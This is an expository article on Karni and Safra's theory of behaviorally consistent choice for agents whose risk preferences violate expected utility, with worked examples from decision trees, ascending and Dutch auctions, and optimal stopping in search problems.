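# Karni and Safra's behavioral consistency: sequential choice without expected utility

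## Why agents that violate expected utility abandon their plans, and what Karni and Safra proposed

Behavioral consistency is a model of how an agent makes a series of risky choices when its preferences do not fit expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Such an agent can start a plan and later not want to finish it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. In the late 1980s, the economists Edi Karni of Johns Hopkins University and Zvi Safra of Tel Aviv University proposed that the agent anticipate this and choose only among plans it knows it will carry out. They formalized the idea by treating the agent as several decision makers, one for each point of choice, and looking for an equilibrium of the game among them.

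### Lotteries and the independence axiom

A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. An agent maximizes expected utility if it assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome and ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The theory rests on the independence axiom, which says that if the agent prefers lottery D to lottery C, mixing each with the same third lottery at the same probability doesn't change that preference. For example, the agent must prefer a coin toss between D and B to a coin toss between C and B, whatever B is. The usual defense is that the agent gets B only when it gets neither C nor D, so B should not affect which of those two is better.

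People violate the axiom in a regular way. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* works through the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both preferences. Under expected utility, the first preference means that u($1m) is greater than 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m) + 0.01u($0). Subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides and adding 0.89u($0) shows that the same person should prefer the 11% chance of $1 million, which contradicts the second preference.

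Evidence of this kind led economists to build theories in which the value of a lottery is not linear in its probabilities. Much in these theories depends on how an agent ranks mixtures of two lotteries. A preference is quasi-convex if a mixture is never better than the better lottery, so randomizing never helps. It is quasi-concave if a mixture is never worse than the worse lottery, so randomizing may help. It satisfies betweenness if it is both, meaning that a mixture always ranks between the two lotteries. Every expected utility preference satisfies betweenness, as do some that violate independence.

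### A pessimistic preference in numbers

One simple preference will serve for all the examples. It belongs to the rank-dependent family, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, and it treats money itself as linear, as Menahem Yaari did in a 1987 theory. Order the outcomes of a lottery from worst to best, x₁ up to xₙ. The value of the lottery is the worst outcome plus each step up, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much:

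V = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)·w(probability of at least x₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)·w(probability of xₙ), where w(p) = p/(2 − p).

The weight w(p) is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, and is less than p everywhere in between. The agent is therefore pessimistic, in that it gives good outcomes less weight than their probabilities. A 50% chance of 300, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 150. Since w(½) = ⅓, this agent values it the same as a sure 100.

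A coin toss between that lottery and a sure 100 gives nothing with probability ¼, 100 with probability ½ and 300 with probability ¼. Its value is 100·w(¾) + 200·w(¼) = 60 + 28.6, or about 88.6. The lottery and the sure 100 are each worth 100, but their mixture is worth less, so the preference violates betweenness. The preference is quasi-convex throughout because w curves upward. Subtracting a fixed fee from every outcome lowers x₁ by the fee and does not change the steps between outcomes, so it lowers the value of any lottery by the same amount.

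### How a plan comes apart

The independence axiom concerns single choices. Howard Raiffa connected it to plans in 1968 with an example that Lotito retells. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If an agent draws an orange ball, it receives a prize Q. If it draws a white one, it may choose between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The agent announces at 8:55, before the draw, what it will choose if the ball is white, and it makes the actual choice at 9:05, after drawing a white ball.

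When Q is $1 million, the two possible announcements amount to the first pair of Allais lotteries. When Q is nothing, they amount to the second pair. An agent with the usual Allais preferences therefore announces the sure million in the first case and the gamble in the second. By 9:05 the orange balls no longer matter, and the choice is the same in both cases. If the agent chooses the same way in both, it goes back on its announcement in one of them.

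Raiffa's argument uses three assumptions. Reduction of compound lotteries means that an agent values a lottery over lotteries as the one-stage lottery it gets by multiplying out the probabilities, which is how the 8:55 announcements become Allais lotteries. Consequentialism, which is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of the same name, means that the agent's choice at a decision point depends only on what can still happen from there, so Q no longer matters at 9:05. Dynamic consistency means that the plan the agent judges best at the start is still the one it judges best at every later decision point the plan reaches. An agent that meets all three conditions in every such problem also satisfies independence, as Peter Hammond later proved. So an agent that violates independence has to give up at least one of them.

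Karni and Safra posed the problem in a small decision tree, which Lotito reproduces. The agent first chooses between Down, which gives it A, and Up, which leads to a coin toss. Depending on the toss, it either receives B or chooses between C and D. The problem arises for any agent that prefers D to C at the later choice but at the start ranks "Up, then C" above A, and A above "Up, then D". An agent with the pessimistic preference ranks the options this way when A is a sure 102, B is nothing, C is an 80% chance of 420 and D is a sure 300.

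| Where the agent stands | Option | Lottery | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Up, then C | 40% chance of 420 | 420 × ¼ = 105 |
| At the start | Down | sure 102 | 102 |
| At the start | Up, then D | 50% chance of 300 | 300 × ⅓ = 100 |
| At the later choice | D | sure 300 | 300 |
| At the later choice | C | 80% chance of 420 | 420 × ⅔ = 280 |

The reversal comes from the shape of w. C offers a prize 1.4 times as large as D's, but only four fifths of the probability of winning. At the later choice, D is certain, so choosing C lowers the probability from 1 to 0.8. This cuts the weight by a third, which is more than the larger prize can make up for. At the start, the coin toss halves both probabilities, so choosing C lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4. This cuts the weight by only a quarter, which the larger prize does make up for. For an expected utility agent, the weight is the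 probability itself, so the cut is one fifth at both points and no reversal can occur.

A naive agent begins with the plan it likes best at the start and does not foresee that it will re-plan at each decision point. It goes Up, intending to choose C, but takes D if the coin brings it to the later choice. It therefore follows the plan "Up, then D", which is worth 100 when evaluated from the start, although going Down would have been worth 102.

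A behaviorally consistent agent works backward. It sees that it would take D at the later choice, so it rules out "Up, then C", compares 100 for Up with 102 for Down, and goes Down. By its own initial ranking, it does better than the naive agent but worse than a resolute agent, which would get 105 by sticking to its initial plan even when it would later prefer to switch.

### The definition

In Lotito's account, Karni and Safra reject the plan "Up, then C" as self-deceiving, and their formal definition reflects the same idea. In *Ascending Bid Auctions with Behaviorally Consistent Bidders*, Karni and Safra (1988) write that a behaviorally consistent bidder "never deceives himself", meaning that he does not start a plan if he can already tell he will depart from it later.

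The formal version assigns a separate agent to each decision point. Write s for a full list of moves, one for each point, and L(i, m, s) for the lottery that the agent at point i faces if it makes move m while all the other agents follow s. The list s is behaviorally consistent if, for every point i and every move m available there,

V(L(i, sᵢ, s)) ≥ V(L(i, m, s)).

Every agent uses the same preference functional V, but they disagree because they evaluate different lotteries. The agent at the start of the tree compares a 40% chance of 420 with a 50% chance of 300, and the agent at the later choice compares an 80% chance of 420 with a certain 300. Reinhard Selten had also split each player of a game into agents in 1975, but for a different purpose. Karni and Safra split the player because the same bidder evaluates strategies differently at different decision points and so has to count as a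 different player at each one.

In the tree, "Down at the start, D at the later choice" meets the condition, since 102 exceeds 100 and 300 exceeds 280. "Up, then C" fails it at the later choice. The condition tests one move at a time and holds all the others fixed. That is enough for an expected utility agent, because in a finite tree, if it cannot gain by changing any single move, it already has its best plan. The pessimistic agent can be stuck with a plan worth 102 when "Up, then C" is worth 105, because it would have to change both moves together and its later agent will not choose C.

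Each agent's best move depends on what the others do, so a behaviorally consistent list of moves is an equilibrium. The kind of equilibrium varies with the problem. For a tree with one decision maker and no hidden information, Lotito describes it as subgame-perfect, which means each agent's move must be optimal even at points that play never reaches. This requirement matters here because an agent's decision to go Down depends on what it would do at the choice between C and D, which it then never reaches. In an auction, bidders don't know their rivals' preferences, so Karni and Safra's 1987 working paper on auctions used sequential equilibrium, which adds beliefs about events the agent hasn't observed and requires each move to be optimal given those beliefs. Their 1988 paper, published in 1989, changed the rule for ties and instead used Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does the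 best it can given the probabilities it assigns to the other bidders' types.

Karni and Safra thus keep consequentialism and reduction: the later agent looks only at what can still happen, and all agents multiply out probabilities. They drop the requirement that the agent follow the plan it ranks first at the outset. The term "dynamically consistent" can mislead here, because some writers apply it to any agent that does what it planned to do. Karni and Safra's agent qualifies under that usage, which Lotito finds in the philosopher Edward McClennen. In McClennen's scheme, the agent gives up the equivalence between a tree and a single choice among the plans in the tree. The pessimistic agent would pick "Up, then C" if offered a single, binding choice at the start, but it goes Down in the tree.

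### From Strotz to Karni and Safra

The idea of choosing among the plans one will actually follow was applied to choice over time before it was applied to risk. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives less weight to dates further in the future. As time passes, each date draws nearer and its weight changes. Strotz showed that the consumer will confirm its earlier plan at every later date only if the weight falls at a constant rate, in the form kᵗ. Otherwise the consumer keeps revising the plan, even though its tastes and means have turned out as expected.

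Strotz described two ways to deal with plans that one would later abandon. A consumer can precommit, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. The pessimistic agent also has a reason to precommit. Any fee is subtracted from the plan's value of 105, and going Down yields 102, so at the start the agent would pay any fee below 3 to have D removed from the later choice. A consumer who can't precommit can use what Strotz called consistent planning, which means choosing "the best plan among those that he will actually follow." This policy is now generally called sophisticated choice, and behavioral consistency is a formal version of it for risk. Strotz also described a person as several selves, writing that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals."

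Strotz deliberately left out risk, and in his theory plans conflict with later choices because the consumer changes the weights it gives to future dates as the present moves forward. Karni and Safra's agent keeps the same preference functional throughout, and the conflict arises only because how much of the original lottery lies ahead changes.

Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari criticized Strotz's solution in 1973. They argued that the best plan among those a consumer will follow may not exist, and proposed treating each period's self as a player and looking for a Nash equilibrium. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, give a related example. Each self counts present consumption in full and all later consumption at half. In period 1 the consumer picks a number g between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − g. In period 3 the consumer chooses between g immediately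 and a full unit one period later, and the period-3 self takes g whenever g is above one half.

The period-2 self can forestall this by accepting 0.4 instead of a full unit, which secures a full unit in each of the last two periods. It does so only when g is above one half, because only then is there greed to forestall. The period-1 self likes that outcome best but also wants g as small as possible, since it consumes the rest. It therefore has no best choice of g, because there is no smallest number above one half.

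Karni and Safra answered in a footnote that the criticism does not apply because of the structure of their games. They did not say which feature they meant, but it is probably finiteness. Their auctions have a finite list of prices, and at each price a bidder stays or leaves. With finitely many moves, one is always at least as good as the rest, so an agent that does not randomize can always find a best move as it works back from the end of its tree.

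Ties remain a problem even then. If D paid 280 instead of 300, the later agent would be indifferent between C and D. Viewed from the start, going Up would be worth 105 or about 93, depending on which the later agent chose. The definition allows both choices, which lead to opposite first moves. Gul and Pesendorfer's version of consistent planning breaks such ties in favor of the earlier self, so the later agent would choose C here.

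### Observing what an agent expects of itself

All of this depends on what an agent believes it will do later, and Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, objects that nobody can observe such beliefs. An agent's ranking of one-stage gambles does not reveal them. Ordinary behavior reveals little about them because, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) point out in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, a plan that an agent abandons does not show up in its choices. Someone who watches an agent go Down cannot tell whether it foresaw taking D or liked A best all along. Siniscalchi thinks that describing the agent as several selves does not help, since it leaves unclear what it means for one individual to adopt consistent planning.

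Siniscalchi asks the agent, at the start, to rank whole decision trees as well as gambles. Suppose the pessimistic agent ranks "Up, with only C on offer later" above A, and A above "Up, with only D on offer later". Its ranking of "Up, with both on offer" then shows whether it is sophisticated or naive. A sophisticated agent is indifferent between that tree and the one with only D, because it expects to take D anyway. It would like to be held to C but attaches no value to merely having C available. A naive agent is indifferent between the tree with both and the one with only C. Siniscalchi makes the sophisticated pattern into an axiom: removing options that the agent will not choose later leaves the initial value of the tree unchanged. With some auxiliary assumptions, including one for ties, the axiom completely characterizes consistent planning for a wide range of attitudes to risk, without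 any game among selves.

The same method can recover the agent's later preferences from its initial ones. An observer offers a tree in which the later choice is between C and a sure amount y, and asks the agent at the start to compare it with a tree that has only y and a tree that has only C. A sophisticated agent treats the first tree as if it had only y when y is above 280, and as if it had only C when y is below 280, so 280 is the value it will put on C at the later choice.

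Gul and Pesendorfer had already used rankings of decision problems in this way for choice over time. They note that a naive agent can also satisfy their axioms for initial choices, because its ranking reflects what it wrongly expects to do later. An observer who assumes the agent is sophisticated can therefore infer its later preferences from the initial ranking, but testing that assumption requires watching the later choices too. To avoid relying on stated rankings of trees, Echenique and Tserenjigmid derive conditions that separate naive from sophisticated agents using only their actual choices. Each test needs the same agent's choices from many menus, which are easier to collect in a laboratory than in a household survey.

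## Bidding in ascending auctions

Karni and Safra developed behavioral consistency for auctions with a rising price, where a bidder decides again at each price whether to stay in. An expected utility bidder can choose a quitting price beforehand and keep to it, but a bidder who violates independence may plan to stay in up to some price and then quit before reaching it.

### Bidding the value of the object

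In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending auction, the price starts low and rises until only one bidder is left, who pays the price at which the last rival quit. Values are private if each bidder knows what the object is worth to her and would not revise that on learning what others think. A bidder's value v for an object A is the price at which she is indifferent between buying it and not buying it, so V(A − v) = V(0).

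An expected utility bidder should bid v, the object's value to her, in the sealed-bid auction. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding above v changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid falls between v and hers, and then she pays more than the object is worth to her. Bidding below v can only make her miss purchases she would have wanted. For the same reason, she should stay in the ascending auction until the price reaches v. William Vickrey, who analyzed the two formats in 1961, called them "logically isomorphic", as *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) recounts.

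This argument rests on the assumption that a bid which does better against each possible set of rival bids also does better overall. The assumption holds for almost any preference if the object is a sure sum of money. A bidder who bids 300 for a sure 300 ends up with at least as much money as she would with any other bid, whatever her rivals do. Her bid therefore gives a stochastically dominant lottery, meaning that her chance of getting more than any given amount is at least as high as with any other bid. The pessimistic preference respects stochastic dominance, so a bidder with that preference bids truthfully for a sure sum in both formats.

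When the object is a lottery, the bidder prefers buying it below v to getting nothing, but she may still pay for a ticket that wins nothing. Stochastic dominance therefore no longer guarantees that she should buy. The purchase is part of a larger lottery that includes the auction's other possible outcomes, and without independence it can make that larger lottery worse.

For such objects, Karni and Safra (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency, Revelations in Auctions and the Structure of Preferences*, show that expected utility is equivalent to each of these properties:

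- (a) dynamically consistent bidding in ascending auctions;
- (b) the same optimal bid in ascending and second-price sealed-bid auctions;
- (c) bidding the object's value in second-price sealed-bid auctions.

A bidder quits an ascending auction exactly at the value if and only if her preference satisfies betweenness, a weaker condition than independence. Some bidders who violate independence therefore still quit at the value, though they would choose a different limit if they had to fix one in advance.

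### The pessimistic bidder above and below her value

Suppose the object is a 50% chance of 1,000. The pessimistic bidder values it at 1,000 × ⅓ = 333.3. She faces one rival, who is equally likely to quit at 100 or 340. In a sealed-bid auction, the rival would bid one of these two amounts.

| Her sealed bid | What she may end up with | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Above 340 | −340, −100, 660 or 900, each with probability ¼ | 91.6 |
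| Between 100 and 340 | −100 with probability ¼, 0 with probability ½, 900 with probability ¼ | 88.6 |
| Below 100 | 0 for certain | 0 |

She bids above 340, which is more than the object is worth to her, because she gives the worst quarter of her outcomes a weight of 0.4 and the next quarter a weight of 0.27. If she beats only the lower bid, the possible loss of 100 carries the heavier weight. If she beats both, the loss of 340 carries the heavier weight and the loss of 100 moves to the lighter one. That move raises the value of her position by about 13. Without it, beating the higher bid as well would lower the value by about 10.

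In the ascending auction, she stays in past 100, sees that the rival is still bidding and knows that he will stay until 340. There is no longer a chance of losing 100, so she no longer gains from giving that chance less weight. Winning at 340 is now worth 333.3 − 340 = −6.7, so she quits. A behaviorally consistent bidder foresees this at the start and values the auction at 88.6. A naive bidder makes the same moves but expects 91.6 at the start. Like the agent in the decision tree, a bidder who foresees quitting would pay at the start to commit herself, in this case up to about 3.

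She can also quit below her value. Suppose the rival is equally likely to quit at 325 or at 500. Buying at 325 for certain would be worth 8.3 to her. But staying in at 325 gives her only an even chance of buying, because she would quit if the rival did not. She therefore faces a loss of 325 with probability ¼, nothing with probability ½ and a gain of 675 with probability ¼. This is worth −325 + 325 × 0.6 + 675 × ¹⁄₇ = −33.6, so she quits. She prefers the purchase to nothing but prefers nothing to an even chance of the purchase, which violates betweenness. If she has a chance q of buying at the current price and otherwise gets nothing, she will stay in up to a price of 1,000(2 + q)/(10 − q). That is 333 when she is sure to win, 263 when her chance is even, and close to 200 when it is very small.

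Against this rival, her best sealed bid is also below 325, because winning at 325 would give her the same lottery. Her best bid is therefore above the value against one rival and below it against another, so no single bid is best against both. *2nd Price Auctions without Expected Utility* (Neilson, 1994) shows how much of the standard theory of auctions for risky prizes fails as a result. Bids come to depend on the number of bidders and on the seller's reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, and there may be several symmetric equilibria. The symmetric equilibrium is unique if preferences satisfy both betweenness and "fanning in", meaning that people become less averse to risk as their prospects improve. Bids then fall as the number of bidders or the reserve price rises, and the second-price auction draws higher bids than the ascending one.

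### The auction as a game among agents

These examples hold the rival's behavior fixed. In their *Annals of Operations Research* paper, also published in 1989, Karni and Safra let all the bidders respond to one another. An auctioneer calls out a finite list of rising prices, starting at zero. At each price, the remaining bidders announce simultaneously whether they are staying. A bidder may randomize this choice with a probability she sets. A bidder who leaves cannot return. The last remaining bidder gets the object and pays the first price at which she was the only one still in. If all the remaining bidders leave at the same price, nobody gets the object.

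The players are again the bidders' agents, one for each bidder at each price, so an auction with two bidders and ten prices is a game with twenty players. Each agent knows the prices at which rivals have already dropped out.

Karni and Safra first prove that, under betweenness, it is behaviorally consistent for a bidder to stay in while the price is below her value and leave once it reaches her value, whatever the other bidders do. Once the price is at or above the value, staying can lead only to a mixture of getting nothing and buying at prices that are no better than nothing. Under betweenness, such a mixture is no better than nothing, so the agent leaves. An agent at a lower price knows that later agents will leave at the value, so staying leads only to a mixture of nothing and purchases that are better than nothing. Under betweenness, this mixture is no worse than nothing, so the agent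 stays. This last step does not hold for the pessimistic bidder, who leaves at 325. If every bidder satisfies betweenness, there is an equilibrium in which the bidder who values the object most wins.

Karni and Safra prove that the game has a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium if every possible type of bidder has a quasi-concave preference. The proof applies a standard existence result, which requires that each bidder's set of best moves, here probabilities of staying in the auction, have no gaps. If two probabilities are equally good for a quasi-concave bidder, every probability between them is at least as good, so the best probabilities form an unbroken interval. A quasi-convex bidder may be indifferent between surely staying and surely leaving but prefer either to any probability in between. The theorem therefore does not cover the pessimistic preference, but quasi-concavity is only a sufficient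 condition, so some auctions with pessimistic bidders may still have an equilibrium.

The remaining theorem describes how quasi-concave bidders play. Karni and Safra approximate a bidder's preference near the outcome "no purchase" by an expected utility preference, as a tangent line approximates a curve. The object's value under this approximation, its local value, is the price at which a very small chance of buying leaves the bidder indifferent. For the pessimistic bidder, it is the 200 found earlier, below her ordinary value of 333.3. For a quasi-concave bidder, it is at least as high as the ordinary value.

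By the theorem, a quasi-concave bidder quits for certain once the price reaches the local value, and in equilibrium she stays with positive probability at every lower price. To prove the first part, suppose that at a price at or above the local value, some mixture of purchases and buying nothing were better than buying nothing. By quasi-concavity, even a small step toward that mixture would then be an improvement. But the approximation is accurate for small steps, and under it no purchase at these prices is an improvement, so no such mixture exists. Below the local value, a purchase is an improvement under the approximation, so a small enough probability of staying makes the bidder better off.

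Reversing the weights of the pessimistic preference, which can't illustrate this theorem, gives an optimistic preference that can. Suppose a bidder gives good outcomes the weight 2p/(1 + p), which exceeds p. The object is then worth 666.7 to her and has a local value of 800. If the price is 700 and the rival is certain to quit there, staying is worth −33.3 and leaving is worth 0, but a coin toss between them is worth 20. At 600, staying for certain is worth 66.7, but staying with probability 0.7 is worth about 80. She may therefore win at a price above her value or leave by chance at a price below it, so the object need not go to the bidder who values it most. This assumes that she accepts the result of her own coin toss, which is itself an issue in the search problems in the next section.

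Karni and Safra's model withholds the object when bidders tie, which they admit real auctions do not do. The rule ensures that a bidder who leaves gets nothing for certain, and each of their proofs compares staying in the auction to that certain outcome. If a random draw settled ties, leaving would itself be a lottery, with odds that depended on how many bidders were still in. They argue that ties hardly matter when the price rises in small steps and bidders' preferences come from a continuous distribution, because a bidder who leaves then almost certainly gets nothing. This is a reasonable approximation, but their model has a finite number of types. Two bidders of the same type who both satisfy betweenness will quit together, so ties do occur in the game they analyze.

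### When the price falls

A descending or Dutch auction starts at a high price, which falls until someone accepts it. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Economists had treated these as the same game because a bidder in either only chooses a price. Karni (1988) proved in *On the equivalence between descending bid auctions and first price sealed bid* that bidding the same price in both is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, and also to dynamically consistent bidding.

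Here a bidder can behave differently in sealed-bid and Dutch auctions even when the object is worth a sure sum, because she has to trade a better price against a lower chance of winning. Suppose the object is worth 720 for certain, and a price of 420 wins with probability 0.5 and a price of 300 with probability 0.4. The pessimistic bidder then faces the lotteries of Karni and Safra's decision tree, with the falling price in place of the coin toss. She makes a sealed bid of 300, because at the start she prefers a 40% chance of gaining 420 to a 50% chance of gaining 300. In the Dutch auction, if the price falls to 420 with no taker, she accepts, because she now prefers a certain gain of 300 to an 80% chance of gaining 420.

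Nakajima (2011), in *First-price auctions, Dutch auctions, and buy-it-now prices with Allais paradox bidders*, derives the equilibrium for sophisticated bidders. Write G(x) for the probability that all rivals have values below x, and g(x) for its rate of increase. Write φ(b, q; x) for the rate at which the price must fall to compensate a bidder with value x for a proportional fall in her chance q of winning at price b. The equilibrium bids b(x) and d(x) then satisfy

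b′(x) = φ(b(x), G(x); x)·g(x)/G(x) in the first-price auction, and

d′(x) = φ(d(x), 1; x)·g(x)/G(x) in the Dutch auction.

The equations differ only in the chance of winning, which is G(x) for a sealed bid and 1 for a bidder who accepts the current price in a Dutch auction. With Allais preferences φ rises with q, so the winner pays at least as much in the Dutch auction as in the first-price auction, whatever the bidders' values. For the pessimistic preference φ is 2(x − b)/(2 − q). With two bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 and a negligible reserve price, a bidder with value 1,000 bids about 614 in the first-price auction and accepts at 667 in the Dutch one. The seller earns 386 on average from the first-price auction and 444 from the Dutch one. With risk-neutral expected utility bidders, the seller would earn 333 on average from either.

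The extra revenue comes at the bidders' expense. *Payoff equivalence in sealed bid auctions and the dual theory of choice* (2002) shows that risk-averse bidders with Yaari preferences, including the pessimistic preference, are indifferent among the standard auctions when values are independent. In the example, the bidder with value 1,000 is indifferent between the first-price and second-price sealed-bid auctions, but at the outset she values the Dutch auction about 14% less because she knows she will accept too early.

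Foresight can make a bidder accept earlier. In Nakajima's example, the price falls from $3 to $2 to $1. At $3, the bidder would most like to wait for $1, but she would accept at $2 if the price got there. She prefers buying at $3 to waiting for $2. If she is naive, she waits and buys at $2. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and buys at $3. Given the rivals' behavior, sophisticated bidders never stop at a lower price than naive ones. Nakajima notes that Karni's 1988 analysis implicitly assumed naive bidders.

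A seller can get a similar effect by adding a buy-it-now price to a first-price auction. When nobody accepts that price, every bidder learns that her rivals' values are not very high. Her chance of winning rises, and she bids more if she has Allais preferences. Nakajima shows that a buy-it-now price slightly below the highest equilibrium bid raises expected revenue when bidders have these preferences, but lowers it under standard assumptions when they maximize expected utility.

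### Experiments

Experiments comparing revenue from Dutch and first-price auctions have had conflicting results, possibly because the Dutch prices fell at different speeds. In laboratory experiments that Nakajima cites from 1980 and 1982, first-price auctions earned more, contrary to the prediction that Dutch auctions would. In the 1982 experiment, the price fell by about 0.75% to 2% of its starting level every second. The Dutch auction earned more in a 2008 laboratory experiment with a drop of 5% every five minutes, and in a 1999 field experiment in which David Lucking-Reiley sold trading cards online with a drop of about 5% a day. Bidders in a fast auction may follow their initial plan because they have no time to reconsider it. But waiting is also inconvenient, which would make people accept sooner in a slow auction whatever their attitude to risk. Nakajima proposes raising the stakes,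 since the inconvenience should then matter less while an Allais effect should persist.

Ascending and second-price sealed-bid auctions also produce different behavior in the laboratory, but much of the difference is unrelated to independence. In a 1987 experiment by John Kagel and colleagues, described in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, subjects quickly learned to bid truthfully in ascending auctions but kept making large mistakes in sealed-bid ones. They were bidding for known sums, so the two formats should have given the same result under any preference that respects stochastic dominance. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) traces part of the gap to how the choice is presented. Showing bidders a rising clock while keeping the sealed-bid rules removed about half of the difference in deviations from truthful bidding.

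Loss aversion is another possible cause of revenue differences between ascending and second-price sealed-bid auctions. In *English Versus Vickrey Auctions With Loss-Averse Bidders*, von Wangenheim (2021) studies bidders who judge outcomes against their expectations and update those expectations as the auction proceeds. With such bidders, the second-price auction earns strictly more than the ascending one, even with independent private values. Chew and Nishimura (2003) report experimental evidence of a revenue difference in *Revenue non-equivalence between the English and the second-price auctions*, but that difference alone does not show that bidders violate the independence axiom.

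A more direct test has people bid for a risky object and measures their attitudes to risk separately. In *Bidding behaviour in experimental auctions under risk and uncertainty*, McCallum, Cerroni and colleagues (2024) had 77 consumers in Belfast make sealed second-price bids for pollan, a prized local fish, with an 8% chance of receiving cheaper herring instead. They found no departure from standard theory when bidders knew that probability, but when bidders did not know it, their bids fitted none of the theories tested. However, the known risk was small. Participants valued pollan only £0.98 more than herring on average and bid in steps of £0.05, so a distortion of the kind Karni and Safra describe could easily have been too small to detect.

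## Search, stopping and random choice

In a search problem, offers arrive one at a time, and the searcher either accepts each one or waits for the next. Karni and Safra (1990), in *Behaviorally consistent optimal stopping rules*, apply their model to a search with a limited number of draws from a known distribution. The searcher cannot go back to an offer she has rejected.

### Holding out for a better offer

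Suppose the searcher has the pessimistic preference and may draw twice. Each draw brings an offer of 0, 30 or 100 with equal probability. She should reject a first offer of 0 and accept a first offer of 100, so only her response to a first offer of 30 is in doubt.

| When she judges | Response to a first offer of 30 | Chances of 0, 30 and 100 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first draw | Reject | 2/9, 2/9, 5/9 | 46.0 |
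| Before the first draw | Accept | 1/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 44.0 |
| With 30 in hand | Accept | 30 for certain | 30 |
| With 30 in hand | Reject | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 29 |

Rejecting 30 lowers her chance of getting at least 30 and raises her chance of getting 100. When she evaluates this at the start, the first effect subtracts 4.9 and the second adds 6.9. Once she is offered 30, rejecting it would mean giving up a certainty, so the first effect subtracts 15 and the second adds only 14. She therefore plans to hold out for 100 but accepts 30 when it is offered.

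A naive searcher and a behaviorally consistent one both accept the 30, but they value the search differently. If someone offers each 45 not to search, the naive searcher refuses because she expects the search to be worth 46, and then carries out a plan worth 44. The consistent searcher foresees that she would accept the 30, so she takes the 45.

### When a reservation level exists

A reservation level is the lowest offer a searcher accepts at a given stage. *Behaviorally consistent optimal stopping rules* proves that searchers with quasi-convex preferences have a reservation level at each stage, while quasi-concave preferences lead searchers to randomize.

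The first half holds because she can't return to rejected offers, so the lottery she faces if she continues doesn't depend on the offer she is holding. If she must choose between accepting and continuing without randomizing, she accepts any offer worth at least as much to her as that lottery. In the example, the last draw is worth 29, so her reservation level at the first draw is 29. She could also let a coin decide, but under quasi-convexity that never makes her better off.

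Choosing at random can help when preferences are quasi-concave. Suppose an optimistic searcher has the weight w(p) = 2p − p², and her last draw is an even chance of 100, which she values at 75. If she holds an offer of 75, accepting and rejecting are equally good, but a coin toss between them gives her 100 with probability ¼, 75 with probability ½ and nothing with probability ¼. She values the coin toss at 75 × 0.9375 + 25 × 0.4375 = 81.25.

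She gains from randomizing at other offers too. Her best probability of accepting an offer x between 50 and 100 is (x − 50)/50, so she accepts 60 a fifth of the time and 90 four fifths of the time. She has no reservation level because her probability of accepting rises gradually with the offer. *Optimal Stopping and the Sufficiency of Randomized Threshold Strategies* (2017) makes a similar distinction for processes that move continuously. A fixed threshold is enough for a quasi-convex objective, but other objectives may require a random one.

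### Searching without a limit

In *Unbounded Behaviorally Consistent Stopping Rules*, Karni and Safra (1994) remove the limit on the number of draws and charge a cost for each. With quasi-convex preferences, consistent strategies still have reservation levels and are limits of the strategies for searches with a capped number of draws. Unlike in expected utility search, however, reservation levels need not rise with the number of draws allowed, and they may not be unique when that number is unlimited.

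Both failures are easy to see under a harsher kind of pessimism. Suppose a searcher values a lottery at the midpoint between its expected value and its worst outcome. This preference is quasi-convex, because a mixture of two lotteries averages their expected values but takes the lower of their worst outcomes. Each draw costs 20 and brings 0 or 100 with equal probability. She always accepts 100, and fees she has already paid don't affect her choices.

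| Draws still allowed | What she will do if she continues | Expected value | Worst outcome | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw once | 30 | −20 | 5 |
| 2 | Draw up to twice | 45 | −40 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Draw up to three times | 52.5 | −60 | −3.75 |
| 4 | Draw once | 30 | −20 | 5 |

The value of continuing is her reservation level. With three draws left, it is negative, so she would rather accept 0 than continue. So with four left, she knows she will stop after one draw whatever it brings, and continuing is again worth 5. The pattern repeats every three draws. Being allowed another draw can make this searcher worse off because she knows she would use it, whereas an expected utility searcher could not lose from it, since she could plan to ignore it.

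Without a last draw, nothing fixes where the pattern starts. She may accept 0 on draws 1, 4, 7 and so on, on draws 2, 5, 8 and so on, or on draws 3, 6, 9 and so on. All three strategies are behaviorally consistent, and at the start they are worth 5, 2.5 and −3.75. The first seems the natural choice, but a searcher who picks it and then draws 0 could argue in the same way for restarting the pattern, which would be worth 5 to her, instead of accepting 0. The equilibrium holds only if she doesn't expect her later selves to reason like that.

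### Tossing the coin again

The optimistic searcher has a different problem. With an offer of 75, she values the coin toss at 81.25, but once the coin has landed she has only an option worth 75. She then wants to toss again, and this happens after every toss. With an offer of 80, her best plan is to accept with probability 0.6, which she values at 84. But if the random device selects rejection, she will ignore it, because the last draw is worth only 75 and she can still take the 80.

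Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, analyze this problem for players in games. A player first chooses the probabilities of her moves and then, after a random device has picked one, decides whether to make it. Her mixed strategy is dynamically consistent if she is willing to make every move the device might pick. Dekel, Safra and Segal compare only definite moves at the second step because, they argue, reconsidering matters only when the player has to act. Accepting and rejecting are equally good at 75, so the coin toss there passes this test even though the player would like to toss again. The randomization at 80 fails the test.

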